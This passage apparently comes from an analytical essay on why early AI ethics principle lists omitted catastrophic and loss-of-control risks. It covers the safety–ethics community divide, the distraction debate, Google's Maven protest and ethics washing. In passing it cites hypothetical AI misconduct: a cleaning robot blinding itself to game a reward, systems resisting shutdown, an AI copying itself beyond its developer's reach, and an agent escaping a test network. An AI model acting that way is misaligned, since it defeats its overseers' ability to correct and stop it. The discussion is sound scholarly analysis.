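The researchers a drafter knew probably influenced how urgent each danger seemed. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described "two seemingly separate communities", one concerned with the near-term effects of AI and the other with its long-term effects, as Prunkl and Whittlestone report in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). The lists drew more of their subjects from the AI ethics community than from the AI safety community. But neither community wrote most of the lists, which also left out much that the ethics community cared about.

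### How the two communities formed

AI safety began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago. Many of the field's leading researchers say his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them in, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

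Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path. A computer science student joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums on the same subject, and takes a job building language models in the hope of making them safer. Researchers often published on one of those forums, LessWrong, instead of in journals. When Krueger asked why, some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper. AI safety still had no conference of its own in 2021, only workshops and panels at larger ones, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

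By 2018, the AI ethics community had a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented a study there that year showing that commercial software classified gender less accurately for some groups of people than for others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this community's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, AI ethics researchers tend to look for an old injustice in the data or the institution, while safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective.

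Outsiders could easily miss the difference between AI ethics and AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a talk by Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson admitted that a few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". If Aaronson could not tell them apart in 2022, a company lawyer drafting principles in 2017 probably did not realise there was a choice between the two.

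### Who supplied the authors?

Hagendorff suggested that the guidelines omitted AGI because computer scientists had written most of them, rather than philosophers or members of other "speculative disciplines". He added that fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and that real experts found the idea rather absurd. The 2016 surveys of AI researchers don't support that last claim.

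The documents in his own sample came from a more mixed group. Four of the 21 came from the AI ethics community: three reports by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and a set of principles from researchers on algorithmic fairness. Three came wholly or partly from people worried about advanced AI: the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Governments, companies and professional associations issued most of the other 14.

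Those fourteen documents also often left out the ethics community's concerns. Hagendorff found the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling, in only one document, AI Now's 2018 report. Protection for whistleblowers appeared in two, and the lack of diversity among AI developers in six, half of them AI Now's. Researchers on bias and labour therefore had reason to complain about the lists too, and had not shut safety researchers out by filling the lists with their own concerns.

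### Templates made for patients, customers and citizens

The ethics side had its largest influence through ready-made frameworks. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) set out to combine six existing sets of principles, 47 principles in all, for a European audience. It sorted them under the four standard principles of biomedical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* traces these four to the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *AI4People* added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

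The thirteen authors included several law professors, Francesca Rossi of IBM, a representative of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and Effy Vayena of a health ethics laboratory in Zurich, who later co-wrote the survey of 84 guidelines with Jobin. The article appeared in November 2018, and a month later the EU expert group's draft set out the same five principles. Luciano Floridi and Virginia Dignum had both helped write the framework the group was using. By one report, they threatened to leave the group over its section on AGI.

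The Asilomar principles were among the six sets, so Floridi and colleagues had to fit the Asilomar warnings into their framework. They placed self-improving AI and caution about future capabilities under avoiding harm, next to privacy. They treated control under autonomy, as a matter of how much people choose to delegate. They wrote that people should always be able to take a decision back, like a pilot who turns off the autopilot. This rule is sensible for a system that responds to the switch, but the Asilomar principles also covered systems that might not. The framework's recommendations deal mostly with courts, audits, explanations, compensation and insurance. The warning about self-improving AI could fade without anyone objecting to it, because none of the framework's five headings was made for it.

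Drafters also borrowed from data protection and human rights law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, protects information about an identified or identifiable person. It gives that person rights, including the right to have a human review certain automated decisions. Many promises of human oversight in principle lists resemble this right. In human rights law, people hold the rights, states owe the duties, and a court can order a remedy.

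Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan because of her sex. Biomedical ethics condemns the injustice, data protection law lets her ask for a human review, and human rights law forbids the discrimination. Now suppose an AI system has copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach, but has not yet injured anyone. There is no decision to appeal, and the usual remedies (review, correction, compensation) depend on someone still being able to change what the system does. None of the three frameworks prompts a drafter to ask beforehand whether people could lose the ability to stop a system, although all three would condemn any deaths it caused, and the right to life obliges states to guard against some known dangers.

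The lists could also have drawn on nuclear power, aviation and laboratory biology, which all have rules about containment, testing and when to halt work. The 2017 Asilomar conference met where biologists had agreed in 1975 on precautions for genetic engineering. Floridi and colleagues themselves recommended learning from the aerospace industry how to handle mishaps, and proposed an AI agency like the one that supervises medicines in Europe.

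The borrowed frameworks made it easy to omit loss of control and catastrophic risk, but did not require it. The EU group's draft used the biomedical principles but also included a section on self-improving AGI, in a separate list of concerns.

### Principles that came with tools

Hagendorff noticed that the most common principles, such as privacy and fairness, were the ones for which engineers had or could build technical fixes. By 2018 several large companies had released software for finding bias, including Google's What-If Tool and Facebook's Fairness Flow, and researchers had developed ways to train AI systems without exposing personal data. A company that promised fairness could show customers a product, but in 2018 no equivalent product existed for keeping control of an AI system more capable than its makers.

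The availability of a fix explains part of the pattern at best, and it explains why fairness was so common better than why catastrophic risk was so rarely mentioned. The common good, sustainability and well-being, which Hagendorff counted as one category, appear in 15 of his 21 documents, even though no toolkit delivers them. The causation may also run the other way, since companies had more reason to build fairness tools once everyone was promising fairness.

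### The safety researchers who spoke of accidents

Safety researchers won a hearing in mainstream machine learning partly by leaving catastrophe out themselves. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Three of the six authors worked at Google, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

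- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Oversight that is too expensive to give often: it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones, though it can rarely ask whose they are.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
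- Unfamiliar surroundings: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

All five problems could also occur in a very powerful system. An AI system that disables its own camera to earn a reward has the same kind of fault as one that deceives its supervisors. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute near the end under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasted those groups' work with their own experiments. They mentioned systems that resist shutdown only in passing, and put deliberate misuse in a separate category, "abuse", which they did not discuss.

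"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differed from earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly in vocabulary. The paper thanked several people from effective altruist organisations and Nick Bostrom's institute for their comments, and co-author Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It also said that preparing for larger accidents was "worthwhile and prudent", even though the risk was hard to gauge.

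Their wording suited companies well. In its 2018 principles, Google promised to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm" and to follow good practice in AI safety research. This is very close to the language of accidents, and the safety community's ideas had probably reached the list through Google's own researchers. The list doesn't mention catastrophe, so it stays at step 2.

Researchers were just as reticent in other technical writing. In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested several reasons: most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, which made better examples; computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work might do; and the subject's origins in science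 fiction put some academics off. Many researchers who took extinction seriously thus avoided discussing it even in technical papers, which have far more room than a list of principles.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some drafters may have deliberately left out remote dangers to keep attention on existing ones. The argument for doing so was already in print when they were writing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as the source of the worry that misguided fears divert resources. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to Price, who criticises them.

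Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make one of the most developed versions of the case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that AI has long-term risks but object to how longtermism weighs them. As they define it, longtermism lets effects on the far future dominate decisions made now. If a trillion people could live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction counts as ten billion lost lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. Almost no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh that, so present harms get lower priority from the outset.

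Loi and colleagues share Bareis and colleagues' distrust of the precise probabilities in such calculations. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. In their view, human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, and this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues also argue that the focus on extinction suits companies, which can pay for safety research while escaping responsibility for what their products do now. They put AI safety research funding from Open Philanthropy, a large donor with roots in effective altruism, at $336 million.

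The objection to longtermist arithmetic is good, but a person can worry about extinction without that arithmetic, because eight billion people are already alive. The claim that extinction talk suits companies fits badly with the lists, since none of the eleven company texts from 2016 to 2018 used such talk.

Häggström, who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, defends that side. He argues that attention is not fixed, because news about one danger of AI may interest people in the whole subject and so help research on the others. He also found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He considers the main question to be whether the existential risk is real, since discouraging discussion of a real risk would be reckless, and he thinks critics rarely answer the arguments. He is judging his own opponents, but he is right that the charge of distraction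 depends on how large the danger is.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question the common criticism that talk of extinction causes hype and investment in AI. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which in turn caused more concern about extinction.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the dispute stems partly from confusion over terms. People who call issues "near-term" or "long-term" may be referring to how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, or how extreme. These do not always go together. For example, biased software in use today could entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term effect of a near-term system. Near-term and long-term concerns also overlap a good deal, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed this overlap. A method that shows why a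 model rejected a loan application might also help show whether a model is deceiving its developer.

Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that dividing the field in two may lead researchers to neglect whatever falls in between. That could help explain why the lists omitted mass-casualty misuse. Such misuse does not require AGI, so it is not a typical long-term subject, but it is too speculative and extreme to be a typical near-term one. Researchers did not neglect it entirely, however, as the 2018 report on malicious uses shows.

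### Testing the charge of distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had another 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

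The table shows the average change among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
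| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

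Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Experts can also hold both concerns at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose most common worries included weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, disinformation and dangerous capabilities.

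These experiments are good evidence about readers but much weaker evidence about committees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in a committee writing a short list, because it may have to drop one principle to add another, while a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another.

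### How separate are they?

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 (9.5%) were about both.

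They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers and reported that 83.1% of ties stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. They found that only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

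The headline figure probably exaggerates the division. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had a mixed record, with papers or keywords from both subjects. Yet the three percentages fit together exactly if every tie in the calculation joined two people labelled either safety or ethics. The mixed authors must then have been left out or assigned to a side, although they are the best evidence of contact between the communities. Most papers probably belong clearly to one subject, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly seem to have touched on both.

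The data begin in 2020, after most of the principle lists had appeared, so they cannot show how separate the communities were when those lists were written.

### Cause or accompaniment?

The division did affect some texts. Floridi and colleagues knew of the Asilomar warnings and placed them under headings taken from medical ethics, which the EU group then adopted. Lawyers and medical ethicists used the frameworks they knew. A safety researcher on the AI4People committee might have asked for a heading on control, much as the IEEE gave AGI its own committee.

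Many people on the two sides of the division knew one another, so it did not shape the lists by keeping them ignorant. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, both of AI Now, had been at Asilomar. So had Rossi, who signed the principles there and later co-wrote *AI4People*, a framework with no heading for existential risk.

The division seems to have accompanied the omissions in the company lists rather than caused them. Google and DeepMind employed leading safety researchers and could have quoted them without the ethics community's approval. Safety researchers' habit of speaking about accidents probably influenced Google's wording more than any rivalry between the two communities did. Companies also left out the ethics community's less convenient subjects, such as the treatment of data labellers, which suggests that they chose topics on some basis other than which community raised them.

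Official and company texts began to name catastrophic risks in 2023, even though the two communities were arguing more than before. Häggström describes a surge of complaints about distraction after two open letters on the dangers of advanced AI that spring, and Roytburg and Miller still found two poorly connected networks in data running to 2025.

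## Did companies stay silent to protect their reputation or to avoid regulation?

Most of the subjects that companies left out of their lists, from badly paid data labelling to catastrophe, were awkward for a business to raise. Leaving them out could have helped companies avoid alarming the customers, staff and investors who read these lists. It could also have helped them convince legislators, who read the lists too, that the industry can regulate itself.

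Suppose a hospital is choosing software to read X-rays, and one supplier's principles warn that people may one day lose control of advanced AI. The warning has nothing to do with X-rays, but the hospital's managers would have to explain it to their board, and they could avoid that by choosing a supplier whose principles left it out. Leaving out a problem that customers had already heard about was riskier. By 2018 researchers and journalists were reporting on biased software, so a company that did not mention fairness might have looked evasive.

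A company that wanted to avoid regulation would also have reason to name the harms it could plausibly manage and leave out those that made self-regulation look reckless. If a recruitment tool turns out to be biased, its maker can test it, correct it and compensate the people it rejected, so a legislator might reasonably let companies try to solve the problem themselves. Nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards, so a legislator who believed a product could cause one would have good grounds to ban it, or to demand a licence before anyone built it, as governments do for nuclear power stations.

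That reasoning depends on legislators being likely to act on such a warning, and in the United States they were not. The White House concluded in 2016 that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. OpenAI wrote about the dangers of AGI in its 2018 Charter, and no government responded by requiring it to get a licence.

### A list written to end a protest

Google's 2018 principles are the best-documented case of a company writing its list under pressure. In March 2018 news broke that Google had secretly agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against the contract, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

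The leaked emails date from September 2017, when Google had just won the contract. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that it would be "red meat to the media" and reminded them of Elon Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war. Google Cloud had spent the year promoting "democratizing AI", and Li had been discussing "humanistic AI" with Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business. "I'd be super careful to protect these very positive images," Li wrote. Aileen Black of the defence sales team expected the news to leak anyway and wanted Google to release it on its own terms.

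Li's email is direct evidence that a senior AI scientist at Google saw public fear of AI as a threat to the company's image, and that she associated this fear with Musk. But she was discussing how to announce a contract, nine months before the principles appeared. Nothing in the published emails is about the wording of a principle list or about losing control of an AI system.

Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but Black had written in the emails that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that the programme's budget was expected to grow to $250 million a year. She also linked the work to a much larger cloud computing contract. On 1 June 2018, the day after The Intercept published its story, Google said it would let the contract expire the following March (The Intercept, 2019). Google was therefore willing to give up a good deal of future revenue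 to calm its employees, who were probably the most important audience for the principles it published that month.

Google was using its principles to respond to critics before anyone outside the company had read them. In May, a spokesperson told reporters that the principles under development ruled out the use of AI in weapons. People who write a list to settle a scandal tend to start from what the critics are angry about. The protesters at Google objected to helping drones find targets, and the finished list ruled out weapons. Few, if any, protesters were asking what Google would do if an AI system evaded shutdown, so the drafters could have left that question out without wanting to hide it.

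Reaction to scandal only partly explains the omission, even at Google. Google's list also covers privacy, fairness and scientific standards, none of which was the main complaint about Maven, so the drafters looked beyond the scandal and still left out catastrophic risk. The explanation is also hard to extend to SAP, Sony or IBM, whose lists are not known to have followed a comparable revolt.

Fear of a staff revolt may have shaped Google's 2018 list, but staff pressure has since lost much of its force. Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal.

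### What executives said aloud

Some technology executives dismissed the danger openly. In June 2015 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a Bloomberg conference that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a tool that people control and limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity* also reports that he declined to name the members of the board that Google had created to keep DeepMind's work safe and legal.

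Suleyman had signed the open letter on robust and beneficial AI five months earlier. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that people should take the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. This is compatible with his complaint at the conference that extinction had crowded out other safety questions. Even so, he gave a business audience a more reassuring message than the letter's signatories had discussed among themselves.

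Suleyman held the same view eight years later, after he had left DeepMind. Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, quotes him as saying there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about. He has also complained that officials who heard about superintelligence decided the subject was speculative and not for them, and he advised people to focus on misuse instead. He was probably sincere, since he kept this view after changing employers. His view may also be the best available clue to why DeepMind's ethics unit published principles in 2017 that did not mention safety, although there is no record of whether he influenced their wording.

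In a live broadcast in July 2017, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "really negative" and "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*). He added that people needed to be careful about what they built and how others would use it.

Zuckerberg was answering a question about Musk's demand for early regulation of AI, and according to TechCentral he also said that people should not call for progress to slow down. Musk was the best-known person warning of catastrophe that summer, so an executive who agreed with his warning would have had trouble explaining why he opposed new laws. Avoiding regulation is therefore a more plausible motive than the White House's relaxed attitude would suggest, but an unscripted answer is not enough to tell whether Zuckerberg was protecting Facebook from regulation,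 defending its image or giving his honest opinion.

Neither man was discussing a principle list, and Facebook wrote none of the eleven company texts from 2016 to 2018, though it helped to found the Partnership on AI. Both men also spoke about the subject, so if companies had agreed that it was safest never to mention it, these executives did not comply.

### How Google edited its scientists

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) is a rare account of how a company's other departments can alter what its researchers write. That year, Google began asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

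One of these papers was about aligning recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube, with human values. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm.

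If Google edited technical papers this closely, someone from those departments probably looked at its public principles too. But Google introduced the review two years after it published the principles. The sensitive topics that Reuters names include bias in Google's own services, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry and China, but not loss of control.

Bias was on that list, which complicates the idea that companies considered it a safe subject. Google was willing to oppose unfair bias as a general principle in 2018, but in 2020 it was nervous about a study that might find bias in its products. It was apparently worried about having a specific fault attributed to it. Like a general principle against bias, a principle about catastrophic risk need not identify a fault in any product, so a company could have treated the two subjects alike.

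The wish to protect their image explains why IBM, ITI and Google all endorsed human control without describing what would happen if it failed. Communications staff often prefer to name the virtue and leave out the danger. This motive therefore explains the many texts at step 2 of the scale better than the complete silence of DeepMind's text.

### The charge of ethics washing

When many of the lists were still new, critics accused companies of using ethics to hold off regulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credited the term "ethics washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argued that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for companies that did not want binding rules and for governments unable or unwilling to write them.

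Wagner's main corporate example is DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the breach. In Wagner's view, the company was claiming high ethical standards while avoiding legal responsibility.

He proposed six minimum tests for a serious ethical commitment:

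- People with a stake in the technology take part early and regularly.
- Someone independent can oversee the work.
- The organisation explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- Its list of standards is stable, and it can justify choosing those values over others.
- Ethics does not replace human rights.
- The organisation states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict.

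Only the demand that companies justify their choice of values is relevant to catastrophic risk. To meet it, a company would have to explain why it included privacy but left out loss of control. None of the eleven company texts did this, though IBM's came closest by claiming that its systems would never gain independent agency.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the EU expert group, made the accusation more directly in April 2019. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders in Paris that companies cultivated ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. According to Klöver and Fanta, he reasoned that the longer the debate lasts, the longer a company can go on before a law disrupts its business. He cited as examples the guidelines of companies from Google to SAP and an AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook was funding. He also thought that politicians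 sometimes used such debates as a substitute for legislation. Haggstrom agreed with his remarks on "ethical white-washing".

In November 2018 the expert group suspended its discussion of laws, a subject for its second report, because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta observe that this suited the industry's lobbyists, who saw little need for stricter laws.

Smuha, who had coordinated the group, replied that critics were blaming the group for the task it had been given. An expert group cannot make binding rules, and the guidelines state that they do not replace regulation. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had announced a pause in new legislation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules for its "critical concerns". It also suggested compulsory audits and advance oversight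 for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, answered Smuha in the same law journal and called the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement". Smuha has the stronger case on whether ethics prevented regulation, since the EU later passed the AI Act and drew on the group's work in writing it. Whether ethics delayed regulation is harder to judge, because nobody knows how fast the EU would have moved without the guidelines. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against overcorrecting by equating ethics itself with shallow corporate gestures.

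Even if the accusation is entirely fair, it explains why companies published principles, but not why they chose some risks over others. Wagner does not discuss superintelligence. A cynical company might even have preferred to write about extinction, because most experts expected such a disaster to be decades away and a promise to prevent it would have been very easy to keep, whereas protecting privacy can mean giving up valuable data this year. The argument explains the omission only if we add that companies feared what legislators would do if they took the disaster seriously.

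### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined whether companies might encourage doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He distinguished scepticism that aims at better understanding from "politicized" scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. The tobacco industry provided the model for politicized scepticism in the 1950s, when it responded to evidence linking smoking to cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled and regulation therefore premature. Fossil fuel companies later used similar methods against climate science.

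Baum thought AI was unusually well suited to the strategy of promoting doubt to avoid regulation. Regulation could reduce large companies' profits, and they would not need to invent or pay for doubters because many computer scientists were already sincerely sceptical. The scientists who know most about AI often work for the companies that sell it, unlike the researchers who linked smoking to cancer, who worked outside the tobacco industry. Nobody can test whether superintelligence would be catastrophic without first building it.

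Baum found little evidence that this had already happened. There were no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks on worried scholars. In the corporate world he found only hints, such as sceptical remarks by Zuckerberg and by Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company. Facebook was under pressure at the time over fake news and elections, which gave it a reason to play down any risk from computers, but Baum treated this explanation of Zuckerberg's remarks as conjecture. A survey he cited found that only two of 45 AGI projects were dismissive of the technology's risks. He noted that a parent company could still be dismissive when its researchers were not, just as ExxonMobil's publicity had cast doubt on climate science that its own scientists confirmed.

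The comparison with tobacco fits Google's 2016 reply to the White House, in which Google referred to speculative dangers and asked for cautious regulation, better than it fits the principle lists. Tobacco companies had to publish something to spread doubt, whereas nearly all the AI companies' lists don't mention catastrophe at all.

Baum also described a motive unrelated to profit. AI researchers had made grand predictions before and suffered for it. In 1973, a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government's research council to slash its funding for the field. Researchers who remembered such episodes might avoid talking about superintelligence because it sounded like the hype that had embarrassed them. Baum expected this motive to matter less during a boom, but unlike theories about companies, it can also explain why universities and professional associations were reticent.

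### The opposite accusation

Since 2023, critics have more often accused AI companies of talking about extinction too much than too little. They suspect these warnings benefit the companies in three ways. Warning that a product could end civilisation advertises it as extremely powerful. Focusing on a future disaster also distracts from present harms. And an expensive licensing system might suit large companies and hurt smaller competitors that can't afford it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

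Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) make an elaborate version of the case in *Talking existential risk into being*. They examine the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause extinction if nobody controls it. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that an honest contribution to public debate must be true, sincere and right by the norms of its setting. A statement that fails any of these tests can be rejected as strategic, an attempt to influence people by some means other than a better argument. They conclude that the extinction argument is weak on all three counts and risks steering AI towards the "economic interests of the few".

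They point to Britain in 2023. After Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, journalists suggested that he had adopted the industry's message about existential threats. Just before his government's AI summit that November, 122 non-governmental organisations signed an open letter complaining that industry dominated the discussion and the summit neglected the people these organisations represented.

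This is fair evidence that companies had privileged access to a government, but it does not show that they were insincere. The objection on grounds of truth is even weaker, because it relies on the view that intelligence and consciousness are not simply properties of matter in the brain. Somebody could accept that view and still worry, since the 2015 argument about shutdown does not depend on what intelligence is made of.

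The dates are also evidence against the idea that the companies' warnings were generally insincere. DeepMind's founders signed the open letter in January 2015, and OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, years before either company had a popular chatbot to advertise. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treated AGI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the companies pursued it in earnest. Companies that sincerely believe in a danger can still exploit warnings about it and lobby for the rules that suit them best.

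### Can the same interest explain silence and alarm?

Critics have accused companies both of hiding the danger to avoid regulation and of exaggerating it to shape regulation. Both accusations could be correct if they concern different companies or different years. A social network in 2017 had little to gain from public fear of AI, while a developer of general-purpose models in 2023 was facing new laws anyway and might have wanted to help write them.

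The theory that companies say whatever suits them is hard to test, because silence about catastrophic risk, alarm about it, and a measured statement in between would all seem to confirm it. Baum's analysis is open to this objection. He expected that companies might deny that superintelligence was possible, deny that it was dangerous, praise their own safety while casting doubt on their rivals', or express concern in order to look responsible, and he added that there was no standard formula. This is a useful list of tactics, but almost any behaviour would be consistent with it.

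A testable theory has to state in advance when silence benefits a company and when raising the alarm does. One version is that companies keep quiet while regulation is unlikely and speak up once it is coming anyway. The OpenAI Charter fits this version badly because no law on AGI was expected when it was published in 2018. A defender of the theory could reply that the Charter helped OpenAI attract researchers who cared about safety. That may be true, but if the defender can add a new audience whenever a case does not fit, the theory is again impossible to refute.

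A better test is to compare companies with governments and campaign groups, most of which also left out catastrophic risk although they had nothing to sell. Companies could still have omitted it for their own reasons, while the others did so through lack of interest.

Other evidence could separate the motives inside a company.

| Evidence | If the company was protecting its image | If it was avoiding regulation | If it gave the danger a low priority |
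|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafts of the list | Communications staff cut a sentence on loss of control | Lobbyists or policy staff cut it | Nobody wrote one |
| Internal documents | Franker than the public list | Franker than anything sent to officials | Little about the danger |
| Replies to governments | Reassuring or silent | Call the danger speculative and ask for light rules | Brief or silent |
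| Behaviour once a law is certain | Little change | A shift from denying the danger to shaping the rules | Little change |

Little evidence of the companies' motives survives. Li's emails show concern for Google's image, and Google's reply to the White House could reflect either an attempt to avoid strict regulation or honest doubt. No early draft of any of the eleven company lists appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone at these companies removed a sentence about losing control of AI or whether no one proposed one.

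## Did fear of legal liability keep these risks out?

Fear of liability was probably not the main reason companies left catastrophe out of their AI principles. Company lawyers reviewing a draft list in 2017 did have a good reason to cut any sentence about losing control of AI, because if one of the company's systems later hurt someone, the injured person's lawyer could read that sentence to a jury. But they also had a reason to put a similar sentence in the annual report, because US securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks. If liability were the main concern, catastrophe should therefore appear in companies' filings. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, added warnings about AI to their annual reports in 2018 and 2019, but those warnings didn't mention catastrophe.

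### How a public statement creates exposure

In a US negligence case, the injured party has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company was less careful than a reasonable one would have been, and that this caused the harm. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Suppose an AI agent leaves a developer's test network and shuts down a port's computers. If the developer had publicly warned that its agents might do this, it would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable.

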